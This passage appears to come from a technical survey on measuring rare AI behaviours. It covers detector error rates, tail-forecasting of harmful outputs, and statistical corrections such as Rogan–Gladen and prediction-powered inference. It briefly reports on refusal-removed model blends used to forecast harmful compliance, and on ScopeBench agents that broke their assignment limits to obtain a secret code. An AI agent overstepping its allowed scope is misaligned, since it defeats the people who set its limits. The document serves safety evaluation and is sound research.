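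If researchers then tested 10,000 queries in the same way, the highest measured rate would usually be 6% or 7%. The forecast would be off by roughly 0.05 to 0.11 orders of magnitude, which is smaller than the average error of 0.17 in the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast would look successful even though every flag was an error. The keyword labels in that experiment may have been correct, but if they were wrong, accurate forecasts would not have revealed it.

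More outputs per query would reveal this mistake. With 10,000 outputs each, nearly all the measured rates would be between 0.7% and 1.3%, and no query would stand out. But more outputs do not help if f differs between queries. Suppose ten of the 1,000 queries lead the model to write safety warnings that contain the keyword in 5% to 30% of its outputs. If no query has a true p above 1% and the detector makes few errors elsewhere, those ten queries will have the ten highest measured rates, and the line will describe how often warnings contain the keyword.

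Real cases would be less clear-cut, but choosing the ten highest measured rates favors detector errors, just as choosing the most harmful of 25 rewordings did. The average f is therefore likely to be higher among the top ten than among all queries. A calibration set drawn from all queries would underestimate the top-ten average.

False positives could also make the highest measured rates fall on a straight line. Extreme value theory applies to false-positive rates as well as to elicitation probabilities, so the highest values of f may follow a Gumbel pattern too. New queries from the same source would contain more of the same misleading cases, so the forecast would hold up in a larger test. Jones and colleagues found that the top measured rates in the Haiku experiment often fell roughly on a line, but keyword errors that varied from query to query could have produced the same pattern.

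Misses limit how high the measured rate can go. If s is 0.8 and f is close to zero, the measured rate cannot rise much above 80%, however high p is, while the fitted line continues towards 100%. Misses are more serious when they depend on the kind of query. In the exception that Schwarzer and Niekum describe, the test set lacks a rare kind of query, so the forecast is too low, but testing more queries would eventually reveal the error. If the detector does not recognize the harmful answers to such queries, the forecast is still too low, but a larger test with the same detector will seem to confirm it.

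The method of Pernice and Aranguri extrapolates in another direction and has a similar weakness. They blended Qwen 3 4B with a version of it from which the tendency to refuse had been removed. To predict which requests the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 outputs, they measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests at settings where compliance was common, then extended the trend to the original. The method predicted this as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. But GPT-5.4-mini judged which requests the model had answered. If it wrongly flagged one output in 100,000 on average, about 63% of the requests that the model never answered would be counted as answered.

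### The shape of the tail

Fitting a straight line to the top scores assumes that they thin out in a particular way. Statisticians describe this with the tail index, ξ, which measures how quickly values become rarer beyond a high threshold. Among values above the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. As ξ approaches zero, this becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, meaning that the share declines only as a power of y and very large values are much more common. If ξ is negative, there is a hard upper limit. The Gumbel family corresponds to ξ = 0, so Jones and colleagues' line assumes this value for the elicitation scores.

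Zhou (2026) examined whether ξ could distinguish models that look the same by simpler measures in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Two models might have the same average toxicity, both overall and over their worst tenth of outputs, but differ in how quickly the very worst outputs become rarer as toxicity increases. Zhou had four models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters complete 30,000 sentence beginnings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, once each. The classifier Detoxify then gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

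Before the full runs, Zhou set five conditions for counting a difference in ξ between two models. The models' averages had to be practically equal, and so did their averages over the worst tenth. Each model needed enough values above the threshold, the formula had to fit those values, and the estimate of ξ had to stay nearly the same at neighboring thresholds. The difference in ξ had to be larger than 0.10, and the confidence intervals could not overlap.

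The number of values matters when estimating ξ. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that had random noise added to its inputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the estimated ξ was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot estimates used the highest 5% of scores, or 100 values per version. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n values above the threshold. For n = 100 and ξ near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.18 for each estimate and 0.26 for the difference, so chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.28. The formula fit the pilot data well, which shows that a good fit does not guarantee a reliable estimate. Jones and colleagues fit their line to only ten values. They fix ξ instead of estimating it, which reduces the random error, but they acknowledge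 that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set.

With all 30,000 prompts, the estimates of ξ for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2. Values this high would indicate very heavy tails with no upper limit, but a Detoxify score cannot exceed 1. The formula fitted poorly for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1% for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo, the estimate fell from 1.21 to −1.01. About 14% of the scores above this threshold were clustered between 0.9 and 1.

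To remove the limit, Zhou converted each score s′ to its logit, log(s′/(1 − s′)), which can take any value. Scores of 0.001 and 0.999 become about −6.9 and 6.9. At the top 1%, the formula then fitted all four models, and the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.00, close to an exponential tail. Part of the change from the original estimates of 0.9–1.2 came from raising the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1%. But the conversion also had a large effect, changing the estimate for Mistral-Nemo at the top 1% from −1.01 to −0.18.

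The choice of scale alone could produce the apparent heavy tails that Zhou attributes to the upper limit. For small scores, s′ is approximately e raised to its logit. If the logits thin out exponentially with scale c, the share of scores above y is proportional to y^(−1/c), which is a heavy tail with ξ = c. The same outputs can therefore have a light tail when measured in logits and a heavy tail when measured in s′, at least until the scores approach 1, so the tail index depends on the choice of scale as well as the model's behavior.

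Testing neighboring thresholds also helped Zhou identify a difference that probably came from noise. Using logits, Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and met every condition except stability, because Qwen's estimate changed too much at neighboring thresholds. No pair qualified at any of the other four thresholds. A researcher who had tested only the top 3% would have missed both problems and published the difference.

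None of the six model pairs met all the conditions, but this is weak evidence that ξ never distinguishes models. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough on the simpler measures to be compared. At the top 1%, their ξ values differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou also rescored the completions by their improbability under another language model, but the formula did not fit those scores for any model.

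Like the logit, Jones and colleagues' conversion, −log(−log p), removes the upper limit at p = 1. It cannot remove the lower limit that f sets on the measured rate or the upper limit that s sets, because those limits come from the detector and change with its error rates.

A change of scale also cannot correct what the detector responds to. Zhou prints three Mistral-Nemo completions with Detoxify scores between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a sports fan's complaint about a losing team, and an argument between passengers and a driver. All three are full of swearing, which may be why they score almost the same. Zhou's five conditions test whether the scores support an estimate of ξ, but none compares the scores with human ratings, so an estimate could meet all five and still reflect how Detoxify reacts to swearing.

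## Correcting the counts, and where correction fails

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can try to work back from the measured rate m to the true frequency p. Rearranging m = s·p + f·(1 − p) gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimate, from a 1978 paper on disease screening, subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and scales up the remainder to account for missed cases.

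Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and the detector flags 130 of them, so m is 0.13%. The detector catches 80% of true cases (s = 0.8). It made two false positives on 2,000 trusted negatives, so f is estimated at 0.1%. The corrected estimate of the rate is then (0.0013 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.04%.

The subtraction is unreliable because it depends on only two false positives. One false positive would have given an estimate of 0.10%, and three would have given −0.03%, which is impossible for a frequency. If f really is 0.1%, about a third of calibration sets of this size will contain three or more false positives.

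Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance of the estimate ≈ [m(1 − m)/N + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

Here N is the number of outputs, n₀ the number of trusted negatives, and n₁ the number of trusted positives (outputs that people have confirmed show the behavior). In the example, the first term is about 1.3 × 10^−8 and the second about 5.0 × 10^−7. The third is negligible because p is small. The standard error is about 0.09%, more than twice the estimate, so the data are compatible with a model that never shows the behavior.

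About 97% of the variance comes from the calibration set. Even with unlimited outputs from the model, the standard error would be 0.088%. Researchers would need roughly 100,000 trusted negatives, as many as the outputs they are studying, to bring the estimate two standard errors above zero.

Lee and colleagues recommend dividing labeling effort according to how much each kind of label adds to the uncertainty. In this example, that means about 210 trusted negatives for every trusted positive. Their method gives a 95% interval for p from below zero to 0.19%, and they would raise the lower end to zero. The upper end is barely informative, since p would be only 0.16% if every flag were correct.

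### Reading the flagged outputs

People can get much more out of the same 130 flags by reading them. Suppose they confirm 30 and reject 100. Then

p = 30 / (100,000 × 0.8) = 0.0375%

This is the same estimate as before, but its standard error is √30/80,000, or about 0.007%, if s is known. The 95% interval is about 0.025% to 0.054%, which is well above zero. This method took 130 readings instead of 2,000.

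The audit gives a more precise estimate than knowing f exactly would. Even with f known exactly, the standard error would be 0.014%, because the number of false flags varies by chance from run to run. Reading the flagged outputs shows how many flags were false in this run.

False positives are easy to remove because they are all among the flagged outputs, but missed cases are scattered through the other 99,870. If s is 0.8, there are seven or eight missed cases, about one in 13,000. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs would contain none of them 86% of the time, and by the 3/n bound, finding none would still allow up to 150 missed cases in the whole run. With that many, s could be as low as 0.17 and p as high as 0.18%. To show that the detector had missed no more than about ten, people would have to read 30,000 unflagged outputs without finding a case.

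Without a separate measurement of s, confirmed flags give only a lower limit on p. Researchers can search for misses more efficiently by sampling more of the unflagged outputs that scored just below the detector's threshold and giving each of those a smaller weight in the estimate. This helps if misses tend to score high, but not if the detector scores a form of the behavior like ordinary output.

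*ScopeBench* (2026) audited both flagged and unflagged cases. It gave AI agents security tasks in which they had to find a secret code but could reach it only by breaking the assignment's limits, so any agent that submitted the code had broken the rules. In the other 1,213 runs with such limits, a judge looked for violations and flagged 331. An expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts then labeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations in the unflagged runs.

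The judge flagged half of the audited runs but only 27% of all runs, so the audit results need reweighting. If 72% of the flags are correct, about 238 of the 331 are real violations and 93 are errors. Those 93 are 9.5% of the runs without a violation, which is the false-positive rate f. ScopeBench puts the judge's sensitivity s at 100%. But finding no misses in a sample of 50 unflagged runs is compatible with misses in up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs, or about 51 missed violations, so s could be as low as 82%. That uncertainty is tolerable when violations occur in a fifth of the runs. For a behavior found once in thousands of outputs, a sample of 50 would provide almost no information about misses.

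### The auditors' own errors

Let g be the chance that an auditor wrongly confirms a false flag. False confirmations occur at a rate of about f·g. With f = 0.1% and g = 2%, the 100 false flags in the example would add two false confirmations to the 30 real ones. But if the behavior occurred once in 100,000 outputs, the detector would flag an average of 0.8 true cases per run, fewer than the two false confirmations. The audit lowers the floor from about one in 1,000 to about one in 50,000.

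Auditors probably make more mistakes on flagged outputs than on ordinary ones, because whatever misled the detector may mislead them too. Before its audit, ScopeBench compared its judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. The judge flagged nine runs that most annotators considered acceptable, but one or two annotators objected to eight of them. To measure g, researchers therefore need independent second opinions specifically on flagged outputs. Some of the disagreement may also come from how a violation is defined.

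Auditors miss cases as well. In *Catching One in Five*, which studied a food-ordering assistant, two annotators independently labeled 80 conversations. The first found defects in 15 and the second in nine, and they agreed on eight. In seven of the eight conversations on which they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. If the eight they agreed on were also real, the two found 15 defective conversations between them, and the second annotator missed at least six of those. Such misses matter most when people search unflagged outputs, because nothing alerts them to a possible defect.

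### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without separate estimates of s and f. People label a random sample of outputs. The researchers calculate how much the detector overestimates the rate in that sample, then subtract the difference from m:

p = m − average of (flag − truth) in the labeled sample

Both "flag" and "truth" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 2,000 labeled outputs contain two false flags and no true cases, the estimate for the example is 0.13% − 0.10% = 0.03%.

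A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the detector adjust them:

p = true rate in the sample + λ·(m − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the detector. The best λ in the example is about 0.23, nearly the same as the precision of the flags (30/130), so each flag counts as roughly a quarter of a case.

The table compares the methods for the example, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for the two kinds of PPI:

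| Method | Outputs that people label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, s known | 2,000 trusted negatives | 0.090% |
| Ordinary PPI | 2,000 random outputs | 0.074% |
| Human labels alone | 2,000 random outputs | 0.043% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2,000 random outputs | 0.039% |
| Audit of all flags, s known | 130 flagged outputs | 0.007% |

Ordinary PPI does worse than using the human labels alone, because the detector's false flags add more noise than its true flags add information. PPI++ avoids this but improves only slightly on the human labels. All three methods based on random samples suffer because almost every labeled output lacks the behavior. A sample of 2,000 would contain no true cases 47% of the time, and a standard error would then be a poor measure of the uncertainty.

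For more common behavior, comparisons favor PPI over Rogan–Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports that PPI had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals across a wide range of simulated settings, and that a method equivalent to PPI++ in large samples did better than PPI.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless chose Rogan–Gladen, because it still works when the behavior is more common in the calibration set than in the outputs under study. Suppose researchers calibrate the example's detector on a set in which half the outputs show the behavior. The detector flags 40.05% of that set, which is 9.95 percentage points too few. Ordinary PPI would add those 9.95 points to the measured rate and give an estimate of 10.1%, about 270 times the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Rogan–Gladen avoids this bias if s and f are the same in the calibration set as in the outputs under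 study.

### Reusing one calibration set

Measuring s and f on one model and reusing them for another can make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models when only the first had a calibration set. With s − f at 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, reusing the first model's error rates gave a more biased estimate of the difference than the judge's raw rates did, with intervals that contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which used labels from each model, remained fairly stable. In the biology test, the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive.

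Fiedler recommends measuring s − f for each model and checking whether the values differ, and calls this check necessary but not sufficient. At low frequencies it is close to useless. If a second model never shows the behavior, but the detector's f on its outputs is 0.13% instead of 0.1%, the detector would also flag about 130 of 100,000 outputs. A researcher who reused the first model's f would again estimate p at 0.04%, yet s − f would differ by only 0.0003 between the two models.

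The value of f differed widely between ScopeBench's two sets of labels. On the earlier 100 runs, the judge flagged nine of the 26 that the majority considered acceptable, so f was 34.6%, compared with 9.5% in the audit. If ScopeBench had used the earlier value, the corrected violation rate among the 1,213 runs would have been −11%. Yet in 46 of those runs, the agent obtained the secret code and then did not submit it, which proves a violation.

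### Assuming only a range for the errors

A researcher who does not trust any single value of f can bound p instead. Since f cannot be negative, p is at most about m/s, or 0.16% in the example. If f is at most F, p is at least (m − F)/(s − F), which is positive only if F is below m.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into a maximum-likelihood estimate. They choose the values of p, s and f that make the observed labels most probable, while keeping s and f within ranges estimated from the human labels. These ranges narrow as people label more outputs. By default, each is a 75% credible interval, meaning that it has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the human labels and a flat prior.

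In the worked example, the range for f would be about 0.06% to 0.25%, which puts p between zero and 0.09%. The original estimate of f already falls in that range, so the constraint would not change the result. Shen and colleagues report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of other methods that do not divide the outputs into groups. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A 30% reduction lowers the typical error by about 16%, which is too little to make an estimate useful when its standard error is twice its size.

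Shen and colleagues acknowledge that overly narrow limits introduce bias. In the example, capping f at 0.05% would mean that p could be no lower than 0.10%, nearly three times the figure from the audit.

### Corrections that reached zero

As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative, and therefore meaningless, whenever the measured rate is below the false positive rate f. The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, but a reported zero looks like a finding that the behavior is absent, when the data may be too weak to tell.

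Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used this rule when comparing human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A judge decided whether two criticisms of a paper made the same point. It wrongly matched three of 94 calibration pairs, so f was 3.2%. The rule corrects any measured rate below that to zero. For criticisms by two different human reviewers, the measured rate was about 6.0% and the corrected rate was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.0% to 7.7%.

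The judge had labeled 19,901 such pairs, but the correction depended on three errors. The corrected rate would have been 4.6% with two errors and 2.1% with four. The calibration set also contained no pairs of human criticisms. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates carry over to those pairs, and they describe this assumption as plausible but untested. For criticisms by two different AI models, the measured rate was around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than one point.

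In ScopeBench, the correction reduced one estimate to zero. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 runs in which Trinity Large Thinking had not submitted the code. This is 9.3%, slightly below the audit's f of 9.5%. The adjusted share of rule-abiding runs, 95.6%, therefore counts all 16 flags as errors. If the audit's precision of 72% applied to this model, 11 or 12 of the flags would be correct. Precision could be lower for a model that seldom breaks the rules, but someone could check by reading the 16 runs. ScopeBench uses the unadjusted figures as its main result and the adjusted ones only as a sensitivity analysis.

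Correction fails when a detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, the ordering assistant's automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects, though it caught about a fifth of the recurring faults in another batch. With m = 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −f/(s − f), which is zero or negative for any detector that does better than chance.

The check that decided whether a conversation passed missed defects mostly because it ignored the judge's notes and quality scores, not because the judge failed to recognize the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. More calibration labels would not have fixed this, but reading the notes would have exposed many of the defects. The study also calculates that if a check with s near 0.2 flagged 10%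 of conversations, the true rate would be about 50% if f were zero and 33% if f were 5%, but nobody had measured f.

### Dividing the errors out of a coverage curve

Coverage curves require a different correction because they count prompts. If the detector never misses and f is the same for every prompt, false positives multiply the uncovered share by (1 − f)^k. Dividing by this factor gives the right answer on average, but it also magnifies the noise. The table shows what happens with 1,000 prompts, f = 0.0001 and a true uncovered share of k^(−0.2), as in the earlier example:

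| Samples per prompt | (1 − f)^k | Expected prompts without a flag | Prompts that each one represents after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 227 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.0067 | 0.8 | 148 |
| 100,000 | 0.000045 | 0.005 | 22,000 |

At 10,000 samples, the corrected coverage is about 84%, with a standard error of two percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a perfect detector. At 50,000 samples, the true uncovered share is 11%, but the corrected share is 0%, 15% or 30%, depending on whether zero, one or two prompts have no flag. At 100,000 samples, there is almost never a prompt without a flag, so the corrected curve nearly always shows full coverage.

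The effect of an error in f also grows with k. If f is 20% too low or too high, the corrected uncovered share is off by about a fifth at 10,000 samples and by a factor of about seven at 100,000. Forecasts are even more sensitive to errors in f. If a researcher corrects the curve at 1,000 and 10,000 samples and extends it to a million, an f that is 20% too low gives a forecast of 96.4% coverage, and one that is 20% too high gives 89.0%. The true figure is 93.7%. Measuring f to within 20% takes about 250,000 trusted negatives.

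The correction can fail completely if f differs between prompts. In the earlier case, the behavior never occurs, 1% of the prompts have f = 0.01, and the rest have f = 0. At 10,000 samples, the measured uncovered share is 99%. Dividing by 0.37, the factor for the average f, gives 269%.

### Confirming one example per prompt

One confirmed example is enough to count a prompt as covered, however many of its other flags are false. With 1,000 prompts, 10,000 samples each and f = 0.0001, the detector makes about 1,000 false flags. People can read each prompt's flags until they confirm one, then move to the next prompt. They would read fewer than 2,000 of the ten million outputs. Apart from their own errors, the coverage estimate would be too low only because of examples the detector missed.

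This gives coverage at the full sample budget. To get the rest of the curve, people can read the flagged outputs in the order the model produced them. If output 3,200 is the first confirmed example, the prompt counts as covered only at budgets of 3,200 or more. The curve will be noisier than one from the group-counting formula, but that formula requires the number of true successes on every prompt.

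Auditors' mistakes also accumulate, adding at most about k·f·g to coverage. With f = 0.0001 and g = 2%, this error stays below one percentage point up to 5,000 samples per prompt, compared with 100 samples without an audit.

Researchers can also refit a forecast to the confirmed labels. In the earlier Beta-Binomial example, rejecting the five false flags would lower the projection for a million attempts from 25.3% to 13.4%. That is still well above the true 5%, because refitting removes the detector's errors but not those of the Beta-Binomial model.

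If the detector gives a score, a stricter threshold can be worth using even though it misses more real cases. Suppose it cuts the false positive rate f from one in 10,000 to one in a million and also halves the sensitivity s. Researchers can then draw 10,000 samples per prompt instead of 100 before false flags add a percentage point to coverage. If the extra misses are random, they only double the number of samples needed. But the curve will level off too early if the stricter detector no longer recognizes one form of the behavior. Researchers also need far more trusted negatives to confirm the lower f.

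The easiest option is to stop early. An uncorrected curve is accurate to about one percentage point only up to k = 0.01/f, and by k = 1/f it is badly wrong. Between these limits, dividing by (1 − f)^k can work if researchers know f well and it varies little between prompts. Beyond k = 1/f, the correction soon depends on a handful of prompts, and relying on confirmed examples is much safer.

A limited literature search found no study that corrected a whole coverage curve with measured error rates or refitted one to human-confirmed labels. Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K and Bachmann and colleagues' recalculated curves come close because both remove suspect successes, but each uses a second automatic detector whose own error rates are uncertain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* combines a Beta-Binomial model of coverage with measured verifier errors, but uses them to decide how to allocate compute.

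Other work does not correct for the verifier's errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares base and trained models at up to 256 samples and defines success as a positive verdict from the verifier, so false positives count as successes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that false positives make up a larger share of accepted solutions for less capable models, and that large sampling budgets let more of them into training data. But it has no direct observations of the verifier's error rate, so it assumes a fixed one. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* counts an outcome as covered only when an attempt has resolved it correctly and met a stated standard of evidence. When the number of vulnerabilities in a system is unknown, it advises reporting the number of distinct confirmed findings without presenting it as a share of the total.
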